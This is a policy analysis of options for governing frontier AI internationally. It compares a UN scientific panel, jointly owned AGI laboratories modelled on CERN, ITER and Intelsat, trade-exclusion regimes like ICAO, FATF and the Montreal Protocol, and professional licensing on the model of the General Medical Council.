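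The climate record gives some support to the developing countries. Saudi Arabia had a chance to object to the finding in 2021 and did not block it, so its negotiators cannot easily dismiss it as the work of foreign scientists. No government has committed itself to the AI panel's findings in this way. But the right to approve each line did not keep the United States in the IPCC. The Trump administration announced in January 2026 that it would leave. The same right seems unlikely to have won American support for the AI panel, and it would have given the governments that host the developers a chance to remove uncomfortable findings.

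For now, the AI panel's arrangement looks better for a technology with so few powerful producers. But governments can still influence its future. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's mandate in September 2027, and the panel depends partly on donations, as the WHO does. The resolution at least requires donors to make their contributions public.

Companies may be a greater threat to the panel's impartiality than governments. Four of the forty members work mainly for large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. They bring knowledge the panel would otherwise lack, and they are too few to outvote the other 36 members. But they could strongly influence passages about frontier models if few other members know the subject as well. Oweke also points out that governments could not agree on the panel's working methods, so the resolution left them vague.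 Publishing those methods, as Britain asked, would help outsiders judge whether members stay out of discussions that affect their employers.

### The Dialogue in Geneva

The panel presented its report on 6 and 7 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting that the same resolution created. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Despite its vote in February, the United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption.

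Before the meeting, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was help with building AI expertise; most other groups put safety first. The panel's warnings about frontier models were therefore not what many governments most wanted to discuss. Its chairs also declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise their evidence. This protects the panel's reputation, but it also allows governments to praise the report without acting on it.

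Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion in which some participants thought the Geneva meeting had given poorer countries their first real chance to influence the rules for AI. Others found the meeting too abstract. The Dialogue's chairs wrote that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

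The second Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder because its chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The panel will have another annual report ready by then, and the negotiations should show whether governments use it.

### Annual reports on models that change in months

The planet warms by less than 0.2°C during one IPCC cycle, so an assessment remains useful for years. The July report cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks become three to eight times as long in the year between reports. The same report put the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, at 45 per cent. In November, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 model scored 74 per cent when allowed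 to use tools.

The *International AI Safety Report* has had trouble keeping up with AI development. Bengio's team finished the first full edition in early December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, that were far better than the team had expected, and Bengio had to add a note before the report was published. The team published two shorter updates in late 2025 because one report a year was not enough.

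Some findings stay useful longer than test scores, and a parliament could still base a law next year on what the UN panel found about companies testing their own models. An annual report is of much less use to a government that must decide this week whether to suspend a model, and even a two-month brief would come too late. That government needs incident reporting like the WHO's for disease.

The resolution asks the panel to synthesise "existing research", but companies do not publish everything they know. If only a developer's own staff have seen a dangerous behaviour, the panel will miss it however often it reports.

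## Jointly owned laboratories and companies

Several proposals would have governments jointly own a laboratory that builds the most advanced AI, much as they already build particle accelerators together. Their own staff would train and test the models, so governments would not have to wait for a company to publish what it knew. The aim is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. The strictest plans would also forbid anyone else to try to build it, as the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have done with bomb research.

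### Five plans for sharing ownership

Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, published an early version of this idea in the Financial Times. His *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) describes an "Island", a highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks, where experts would work. Companies could sell a system outside the island only once it was provably safe. Hogarth called this a thought experiment, but he also wanted a practical plan to turn the leading companies into something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

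Six months later, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, developed a similar idea in more detail. Their laboratory would first try to build provably safe systems about as capable as the best models of 2023. It would move on to stronger ones only if it succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. It would probably begin with scientific and medical discoveries, which it could share with every member state at almost no extra cost. They suggested Singapore as a neutral site, but proposed no voting rule and did not discuss whether governments would agree.

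Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has long spoken of a "CERN for AI". At Davos in January 2026 he described scientists from around the world taking the "final steps" to AGI together, with advice from philosophers and economists, according to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* He had told Axios (2025) that control of AI had to be international, but he had no specific recipe for achieving that. His more detailed plan, published in July 2026, is for an American standards body, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found five different concepts behind the phrase "CERN for AI".

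The most precise plan is "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications system. The research group Forethought proposed it in a work in progress called *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would own 52 per cent of the project. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15 per cent. Countries that refrained from training frontier models would share 10 per cent, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. The project would hire existing AI companies to do the work.

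In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AI companies in charge and having people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. Host governments would set safety rules, companies would improve their internal governance, and investors would get better protection against a government seizing their property.

| Plan | Who owns it | Who votes | Is outside work banned? |
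|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth's Island | An intergovernmental organisation, as at CERN | Not specified | Yes, for "God-like" AI |
| Hausenloy and colleagues' consortium | Member states | Not specified | Yes, above a compute limit, initially 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Hassabis's CERN for AI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | Governments and private investors | Governments only, by size of shareholding | Yes, for members, above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's permission |
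| Bostrom's open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | Shareholders, within the host government's rules | No |

### Why CERN was easy to share

Twelve European governments signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and it came into force the next year. The convention limits the laboratory to pure, fundamental research, rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income. Each has one vote on the governing council, so Germany, which pays about a fifth of the budget, has no more votes than Slovakia. A simple majority decides most matters, but the council tries to get close to unanimity.

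CERN's large contributors can accept equal votes because so little is at stake for them. Its discoveries, such as the Higgs boson, can't be sold or used as weapons, so a country loses little when its rivals read the results. No company was building giant accelerators, so there was little profit motive to remove from the research, though Hogarth praised CERN for removing it. CERN also didn't need a monopoly. Physicists at Fermilab, a rival laboratory near Chicago, discovered the top quark in 1995.

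A laboratory building AGI would have to reverse CERN's rule on publication. Hausenloy and colleagues propose vetting research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries, and staff who broke their secrecy agreements could go to prison. The laboratory would also need far more money than CERN, which spends somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs a year. Forethought expects the largest AI training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if current trends continue. A country paying a fifth of that would probably not accept the same vote as one paying a two-hundredth.

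CERN is a better model for scientists who want to share computers. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that she wanted to replicate CERN's success for AI. But Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* reports that a spokeswoman called the comparison symbolic and said the plan was normally for EU countries, which would leave out Switzerland, CERN's main host.

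On 2 December 2026, seven EU countries, including France, Germany and Poland, launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory that a consortium of states will own. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that it will study new training methods and models of the physical world. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The governments are considering adding 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips used for AI, which is equivalent to running about 11,400 chips all year. If each were as fast as an H100, training one model on all of them for a year would take about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a third of the level at which Forethought's project would require permission.

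The European laboratory could therefore do serious research, but it would not control anyone else's research. Its founders have not yet settled who may reuse its models and results. The laboratory is also partly an attempt to compete. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* had urged the EU and countries such as Canada, Japan and India to pool the cost of frontier AI, because catching up with the United States or China would probably be too expensive for any of them alone.

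### ITER and contributions in kind

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is closer to the AI proposals in cost and membership. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006. The EU covers about 45 per cent of the construction cost and each of the others about 9 per cent. Members deliver most of their share as finished parts instead of money, because each wanted its own industry to learn how to make them.

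This made the reactor much harder to manage. South Korea and Europe, for example, divided the nine sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel. The edges of the first sections to arrive did not match closely enough for welding, and the repairs took years. When ITER's engineers changed a design, they had to negotiate the change, and who would pay for it, with the national agency that held the manufacturer's contract, because they could not instruct the manufacturer directly.

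In 2006 ITER's partners expected to build the reactor for about €5 billion and switch it on in 2016. Under the schedule its managers presented in 2024, research begins in 2034 and experiments with the full fusion fuel begin in 2039. Cost estimates had already passed €20 billion, and the new schedule added about €5 billion. Contributions in kind were only one cause of the delay. The pandemic also closed factories, the French nuclear regulator held up assembly, and nobody had built such a machine before.

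An AI project could avoid part of this by collecting money and buying its own chips, which are much more standardised than reactor parts. But even a two-year delay would be worse for an AI laboratory than eighteen years have been for ITER, because no one has a working fusion power station yet. If the joint laboratory fell behind private companies or a country that had stayed out, its members would be tempted to leave.

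Dividing the parts among members has had one political benefit, because no country can finish the reactor alone. The partnership has survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia delivered one of the large magnets in 2023. Forethought wants a similar dependence in AI. If technically possible, the project would encrypt each model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and give every founder a part. Decrypting the weights would require the consent of two thirds of the founders.

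### Intelsat and the American majority

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. President Kennedy's government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a private system that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other nations. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964.

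Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, judged by its telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent. Its share would fall as new countries joined, but never below 50.5 per cent, so nothing could pass without it. On fourteen important subjects the Americans also needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes, so they had to win over at least some Europeans. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the Americans needed only another 8.5 per cent for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

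The European governments had considered building a rival to Intelsat but lacked the technology. By joining, they got satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to Intelsat's inventions and a chance to compete for contracts. The Americans also promised to renegotiate the terms later, when Europe would be stronger. They avoided Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country by leaving out the Soviet Union and the UN.

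Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The renegotiated agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the vote at 40 per cent and removed COMSAT as manager of the system over the following years. This is some evidence that a leading country will give up control on schedule, though in this case it was control of a telephone and television network.

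Intelsat's monopoly did not last. The first agreement had ruled out regional systems, but the second created a procedure to allow them. In 1974 the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and German satellite, only if its owners did not compete commercially with Intelsat. This helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001. Few people minded, because competition made international calls cheaper. But a laboratory that existed to prevent a race in AI would have failed if its members began building rivals after ten years.

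### Policing everyone else

Governments cannot monitor AI development elsewhere just by owning a laboratory. *Taking control* (2023), a policy plan that includes the MAGIC consortium, therefore pairs the consortium with a worldwide cap on computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues would have cloud companies block large training runs, while member states tracked advanced chips and checked one another's enforcement. The cap would fall as training became more efficient. A monopoly laboratory thus needs the inspectorate described earlier, which would have difficulty finding small or hidden projects.

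As in the 1946 plan for uranium, inspectors would at least not have to judge the purpose of an outside project. Forethought also proposes excluding countries that break the limit from all AI-related trade. That might deter a small country, but perhaps not China, which has a large market of its own.

### Who controls the only laboratory

If the bans worked, the staff and governors of one laboratory would control the world's strongest AI, and the fear of global tyranny would apply directly to them. *Taking control* promises "democratic oversight", but outsiders cannot easily oversee a laboratory when its research is secret and they have no competitor to compare it with. Hausenloy and colleagues would bar departing scientists from similar work elsewhere, but they concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As a compromise, they suggest a network of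 fewer than ten laboratories with separate scientific leadership.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised internal auditors and a team, separate from the people managing the risks, that estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage. It also calls for a plan in case insiders try to seize power. These measures would help against a reckless manager, but they would do little if the country hosting the laboratory decided to take it over.

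Forethought tries to guard against that by putting half the computers outside the United States and giving the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches. Its draft treaty would also require constraints to stop the AI being loyal to any one country or person. The switches would work only while the models stayed in the project's data centres, and once the founders had agreed to decrypt a model for use, an American government that controlled half the computers might be able to copy it. If any one leader could use a switch alone, a single government could also threaten to shut down a system that hospitals and banks relied on.

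### Would a leading country agree?

Forethought responds to the charge that great powers will never share control by arguing that they would have to share very little. Under the proposal in its article series, other countries would influence only a few large decisions, and the United States would "call the shots day to day". The United States would get foreign money and scientists, and a more secure supply of chips. The other founding countries would have some bargaining power, since Dutch machines are essential for making those chips. The United States also chose to share control in the 1960s, when it needed less from its allies.

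With 52 per cent of the shares, the United States could decide ordinary questions alone, because these would need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes. The United States could also reach that threshold alone if companies, which have no votes, bought the whole 23 per cent on offer and the project counted only shares with votes. Those shares would make up at most 77 per cent of the total, so the American share of the vote would be at least 67.5 per cent (52 ÷ 77).

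The only remaining check would be a rule that two thirds of the founding members must also agree, which means the United States and at least five of the other eight. Forethought includes this rule in its summary of the plan but not in the attached draft treaty. An ally deciding whether to join should insist that the treaty include it.

An American government that rejects UN control might still accept terms this favourable. But the current government wants private companies to lead, and the plan would stop them from training frontier models independently. Unless they won the contract, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would lose a business they already have, whereas AT&T in 1962 lost one it only hoped to build.

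China is the other difficulty. Intelsat could ignore the Soviet Union, whose satellite technology lagged and whose rival network stayed small, but Chinese AI developers are much closer to the Americans. Forethought would encourage China to join, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly for that reason. But China would be a minority shareholder in a project with an American majority, on terms similar to those Gromyko rejected in 1946.

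Bostrom's plan requires much less of everyone. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* explains that it relies on property law that courts already apply. No company has to close its laboratory. In his *Preamble for LessWrong*, Bostrom calls the model "very imperfect" but more practical than the CERN and Intelsat plans, especially if AGI arrives soon. However, it does not by itself slow the race or stop a dangerous project, which he leaves to government regulation and whatever treaties prove possible.

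Shares would also spread wealth better than they would spread control. A Kenyan pension fund can already buy stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and would profit if AGI made the company richer. But Alphabet's two founders hold a majority of the votes through special shares that carry ten votes per share, so all the other shareholders together could not make the company delay a model.

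## Rules backed by access to markets in aviation, finance and ozone protection

Governments that cannot own the leading AI laboratories could still refuse to trade with countries that leave those laboratories unregulated. Governments have used the same threat to make foreign airlines safer, discourage money laundering and phase out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A country can ignore the rules, but its airlines, banks or factories lose business if it does. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed this approach for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*.

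### Certifying countries instead of companies

Under the plan Trager, Kreps and Harack describe in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a group of governments would agree on minimum safety standards and set up an International AI Organization to apply them. A few major countries could start, and others could join later. The plan would not cover military AI.

Each member would then write the standards into its own law. In Trager and colleagues' example, a company would need a licence from its government to train any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. The company itself and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need licences. Data centres would have to account for their chips and turn away unlicensed customers.

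Next, the organisation would check that the country's laws met the standards and that its government could enforce them. It would not normally inspect companies, so OpenAI would have to show its secrets only to American regulators, and DeepSeek only to Chinese ones. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

The certificate is valuable because trade depends on it. Members would refuse to import AI products, or goods made using AI, from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips. If Brazil and the chip-making countries joined and Argentina did not, an Argentine company could not sell its AI software in Brazil and would struggle to buy the hardware to improve it.

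Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with outsiders would lose its own certificate. Normally a government that punishes a rule-breaker loses trade while everyone else shares the benefit, so each government waits for another to act. Under this rule the punishment happens unless members agree to stop it, and no country has a veto. In the compliance formula given earlier, that raises q, the chance that someone punishes a known breach. But Trager and colleagues concede that if one key market left, others might follow and the stronger version of the scheme could collapse.

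The bans would also have to comply with World Trade Organization rules, which restrict discrimination between trading partners. Trager and colleagues think the bans could qualify under the exceptions for safety and national security, provided that no milder measure would work.

### Airlines and the inspectors' inspectors

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets safety standards for air travel. Fifty-two governments negotiated its founding treaty in about a month in late 1944. ICAO audits national aviation authorities using a standard list of questions, such as whether a country's inspectors are qualified. ICAO says that by January 2025 it had audited 187 countries, which oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic.

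The results are mediocre. Countries scored an average of 68.67 per cent between 2022 and 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. Their weakest results included 56 per cent for investigating accidents and 57 per cent for resolving known safety problems. ICAO also reported that nine "significant safety concerns" remained unresolved in six countries at the end of 2024.

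ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, so national regulators impose the penalties. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. The European Union also keeps a list of banned airlines. In June 2026 the list included 154 airlines, 126 of them because of poor oversight in the 16 countries that had certified them, according to Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026).

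Kyrgyzstan had been on the European list since the EU first published it in 2006. After an audit in 2016, ICAO and several governments sent experts to help train its officials. ch-aviation (2026) reports that the country's aviation authority more recently suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, as part of its effort to end the ban. The EU lifted the ban in June 2026. The ban worked, but it took twenty years. An AI regulator that took even two years would be overseeing models that were long obsolete.

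Air travel has become far safer under this system. Trager and colleagues cite 41 accidents worldwide in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. ICAO deserves only part of the credit, because aircraft, navigation and weather forecasting also improved. Airlines also have their own reasons to want safety, since a crash destroys an expensive aircraft and frightens customers.

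The Boeing 737 MAX exposed a weakness in relying on national regulators. The FAA had left much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, the EU a day later and the FAA a day after that. An AI organisation that certified the United States would likewise depend on American regulators to be strict with American companies. But the case also shows that foreign regulators can protect their own people when the home regulator is slow, if they have the expertise to judge the product.

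### A list of countries that banks avoid

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created it in 1989 without a treaty. Its evaluators examine each country's laws and how well they work, and the FATF may put countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix the problems by an agreed date. The blacklist is for the worst cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

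An American bank's duties come from American law, so grey-listing a country does not itself oblige the bank to treat every customer from there differently, as The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) points out. But banks dislike risk and paperwork, and many respond to a listing by checking payments more closely or dropping customers. FATF therefore gets much of its power from private companies protecting themselves.

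Côte d'Ivoire joined the grey list in October 2024 and agreed to a reform plan. It tightened its supervision of banks, gave investigators better information about who owned companies and prosecuted more cases. FATF visited to check the changes and removed the country from the list in October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

Economists disagree about how much a listing costs a country. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. To separate the effect of listing from that of other events at about the same time, such as a recession or a fall in commodity prices, they used machine learning to choose control variables from 2,842 candidates. They found that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of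 GDP (95 per cent confidence interval 4.6 to 10.5). But listings made up only about 0.7 per cent of their observations, and the estimate fell to 4.8 per cent when they counted only the quarters next to the announcement.

Most earlier studies had found smaller effects or none. A newer paper, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), also finds a smaller effect, with banking and capital inflows falling by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, that is about $325 million to $650 million a quarter, compared with $1.9 billion on Kida and Paetzold's estimate, though even the lower figure would worry a finance minister. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after delisting, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships.

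Neither study shows that money laundering has fallen. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but it is easier to pass laws than to catch launderers. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that FATF itself rated 84 per cent of the outcomes it assessed in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness.

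A government could satisfy an AI organisation on paper in the same way, by copying a model law and opening an office without any engineers. FATF tries to catch this by grading results separately from laws. An AI organisation could also grade results, for instance by giving the national regulator's staff an AI model with a known dangerous ability and seeing whether they find it.

FATF has also been lenient with powerful countries. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but had still not put Russia on either list by February 2026, according to Minfin's *FATF додала Кувейт та Папуа — Нову Гвінею до «сірого» списку* (2026). In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating for failing to find out who owned American companies, but FATF did not list it. Congress later required companies to report their owners, but in 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from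 this. FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October and plans to publish it this month.

### Ozone

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Governments agreed to cut CFC production in the *Montreal Protocol* (1987), and Article 4 restricts members' trade with countries that stay outside. Members had to stop importing CFCs from those countries, and later also products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that refused to join would lose customers and eventually have trouble buying the chemicals too.

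Poorer countries had done little to cause the problem and did not want to pay for new equipment. The protocol gave them an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 richer members agreed to a fund that would cover the additional cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member has since joined, and the world has phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. A scientific assessment for the UN projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

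Some countries still broke the rules. Russia said in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, and the other members responded with financial help and limits on its exports. Production of CFCs should have ended everywhere by 2010, but in 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than it should have been. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped researchers trace much of the increase to eastern China, where journalists and campaigners found foam factories using the banned chemical. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back.

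The scientists detected the cheating from outside China because the chemical drifted past their instruments, but no instrument can detect from abroad that an AI developer has skipped a safety test.

The negotiators also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 members decided that this was not feasible. Their decision suggests that the most ambitious part of Trager and colleagues' plan would be hard to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer designed a car's brakes with an uncertified model. Blocking AI services or shipments of chips would be easier.

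### Which conditions AI meets

| | Aviation | Finance | Ozone | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders lose | Routes to rich countries | Foreign investment and banking services | Trade in CFCs and products containing them | AI customers and advanced chips |
| Who controls access | The United States, the EU and China | Mainly American and European banks | The industrial countries that made and bought most CFCs | The United States and its allies for chips, and every large market for customers |
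| Cost of complying | Moderate | Moderate, but high for poor countries | Low once substitutes existed | Low for testing, high for slowing down |
| Shared interest | Strong, because any airline may suffer after a crash | Mixed, because some countries profit from secrecy | Strong, because ozone loss harms everyone | Disputed |

Cheap substitutes made the ozone agreement much easier. DuPont, the American company that was the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell the replacements, and American industry preferred a treaty to strict rules that applied only in the United States. Whether AI has anything similar depends on what the standards require. Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs little compared with training it, so a company could comply and sell almost the same product. A company that had to train a weaker model or wait two years would have no equivalent product to sell in the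 meantime.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent members of the Security Council broadly agree about aircraft and nuclear power but have somewhat different interests in regulating AI. No country gains a military advantage from unsafe airliners, but a government may believe it would gain one from an AI model that its rivals considered too dangerous to build.

The most serious objection is that exclusion works only if the countries imposing it have the market that everyone needs. In AI, that market is largely the United States, whose government rejects international control. All three older systems had American support from the start. President Franklin Roosevelt invited governments to the 1944 aviation conference, the United States helped found FATF, and the US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit Americans far more than it cost them, even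 if no other country took part.

If the United States stayed out of an AI organisation, members would have to treat it as an uncertified country and give up the best American models. That would probably hurt a hospital or software company in Nairobi more than it hurt OpenAI. The 2021 agreement on a 15 per cent global minimum corporate tax faced the same difficulty. It allowed other countries to collect the missing tax if a company's home government charged too little, so in theory it could work without American cooperation. But President Trump withdrew the United States as soon as he returned to office, and the deal then unravelled, according to IPS Journal. In June 2025 the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from its main rules.

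The United States already excludes others from AI markets on its own terms. It has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Belfield, who calls these restrictions "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". The same work points out that the controls provide no way to check who uses a chip after its sale, so even a willing United States would need better technology to enforce an international agreement. Exclusion by nationality can also block more people than intended. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the American export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 shut out everyone because the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice.

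Other large markets could avoid the American veto by setting conditions for companies instead of countries. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Google could meet European conditions even if the White House rejected them, just as a careful airline can avoid an individual EU ban. This approach loses one advantage of Trager and colleagues' plan, because European regulators would need to examine the American company's model themselves. It would also work only while companies valued European customers more than the freedom to ignore the rules, and European governments were willing to risk retaliatory American tariffs.

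## Licensed professions in medicine, engineering and computing

A professional licence puts pressure on individuals rather than on the countries and companies that trade bans target. A British doctor must pass exams, follow a code of conduct and stay on a register, and a tribunal can end her career by removing her from it. Some people want AI developers to work under similar conditions. A writer in the Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, argued that debates about AI focus on countries and companies, although any regulation depends on the individuals who choose a system's data and design.

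### Proposals to license AI staff

BCS, the UK's chartered institute for computing, has called for a licence for every technologist in a high-stakes AI role. UKAuthority reported that BCS hoped to prevent an AI version of the Post Office scandal. The Post Office had prosecuted local branch managers for fraud, and some went to prison, while senior officials knew its accounting software had severe problems. Rashik Parmar, then the chief executive of BCS, told Tech Monitor that doctors can be struck off a register and asked why AI professionals shouldn't be licensed too.

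In 2025 BCS recommended requiring technology workers in the public sector, including contractors, to be registered. It also wanted a public register for high-impact roles, such as work on automated decisions. In a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults, 82 per cent thought people in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards. BCS commissioned the survey and would probably gain members from such a rule, so the figure shows little beyond the fact that the idea sounds reasonable. The public-sector rule would cover a contractor building a benefits system for a ministry, but not a researcher training a frontier model for general sale.

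A law journal article quoted in Schneier's *Licensing AI Engineers* goes further. It proposes that engineers should need a licence to build any commercial AI product, and that they should write the technical standards and police themselves. The aim is to take control of design away from companies.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body, has written standards instead. IEEE 7000, a voluntary standard published in 2021, describes how a design team can identify the values of the people a system affects and turn them into requirements.

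*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) contains the proposal closest to frontier AI. Each developer would appoint safety officers, and those who sign off required evaluations could need a licence from an industry-funded regulator. Officers from all developers would also form a committee that could warn the regulator's board directly. Thomas thinks a licence would give officers "personal accountability and a portable credential", so an officer who resigned could take her professional standing to another employer.

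### Doctors regulating doctors

Parliament created the General Medical Council (GMC) in 1858 and let doctors largely run it. In return for this control and a protected title, they were supposed to protect the public from bad doctors. The usual justification for self-regulation is that outsiders cannot judge medical work. In evidence included in the Bristol Inquiry's *Professional regulation*, Sir Donald Irvine, the GMC's president in the late 1990s, added that nobody can supervise the millions of decisions doctors make in private, so a regulator has to shape the culture in which they make them. AI researchers also make many decisions that no inspector sees, such as whether to spend another day on an odd test result.

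According to the Bristol Inquiry's *Final Report* on children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, between 30 and 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery there from 1991 to 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. Most of the staff were dedicated, and from the late 1980s they had enough data to raise questions, but a "club culture" left too much power with a few individuals. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who collected figures on the deaths, raised the problem with the hospital's chief executive in 1990, but the operations continued for years. Nobody was monitoring the quality of care. The Royal College of Surgeons thought that a national advisory group or the hospital was doing so, while the advisory group thought that the college or the health authorities were.

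The GMC could do little about a doctor who was merely bad at the job. Until 1997 it had to prove "serious professional misconduct" beyond reasonable doubt, and in its guidance in the early 1980s it said it was not "ordinarily concerned with errors in diagnosis or treatment". It also waited for complaints, and if a newspaper criticised a doctor, it did not ask the journalist whether he wanted to make one, although no law prevented this. Irvine admitted that the difficulty of proving misconduct had "left the public exposed", but he still thought self-regulation worked and challenged its critics to produce evidence for something better.

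In 1998 the General Medical Council (GMC) found two Bristol surgeons and their chief executive, John Roylance, guilty of serious professional misconduct, and struck off Roylance and one of the surgeons. It had power over Roylance only because he was also a doctor. Similarly, a professional body that licensed an AI company's safety officer would have no power over a chief executive who overruled her, unless the law required the chief executive to hold a licence too.

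The other case was Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester. A jury convicted him of 15 murders in 2000, and a public inquiry later put the total at 250 (Dyer, *GMC must protect patients says government minister*). In 1976, after hearing that he was addicted to drugs, the GMC gave him only a warning. The inquiry's chair, Dame Janet Smith, did not blame the GMC for letting him keep practising, because it had never received information that he was a danger to patients (*Shipman Inquiry reprimands medical profession*). Exams and codes are unlikely to stop a determined murderer whom nobody reports.

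Smith was much harsher about how the GMC handled complaints in general. "The old culture of protecting the interests of doctors lingers on," she wrote, as The Independent reported. The Health Professions Council's *Report on the 5th Report of the Shipman Inquiry* (2005) noted that in 2003 the GMC's administrative staff closed 65 per cent of the complaints it received. Smith recommended that elected doctors lose their majority on the GMC's council.

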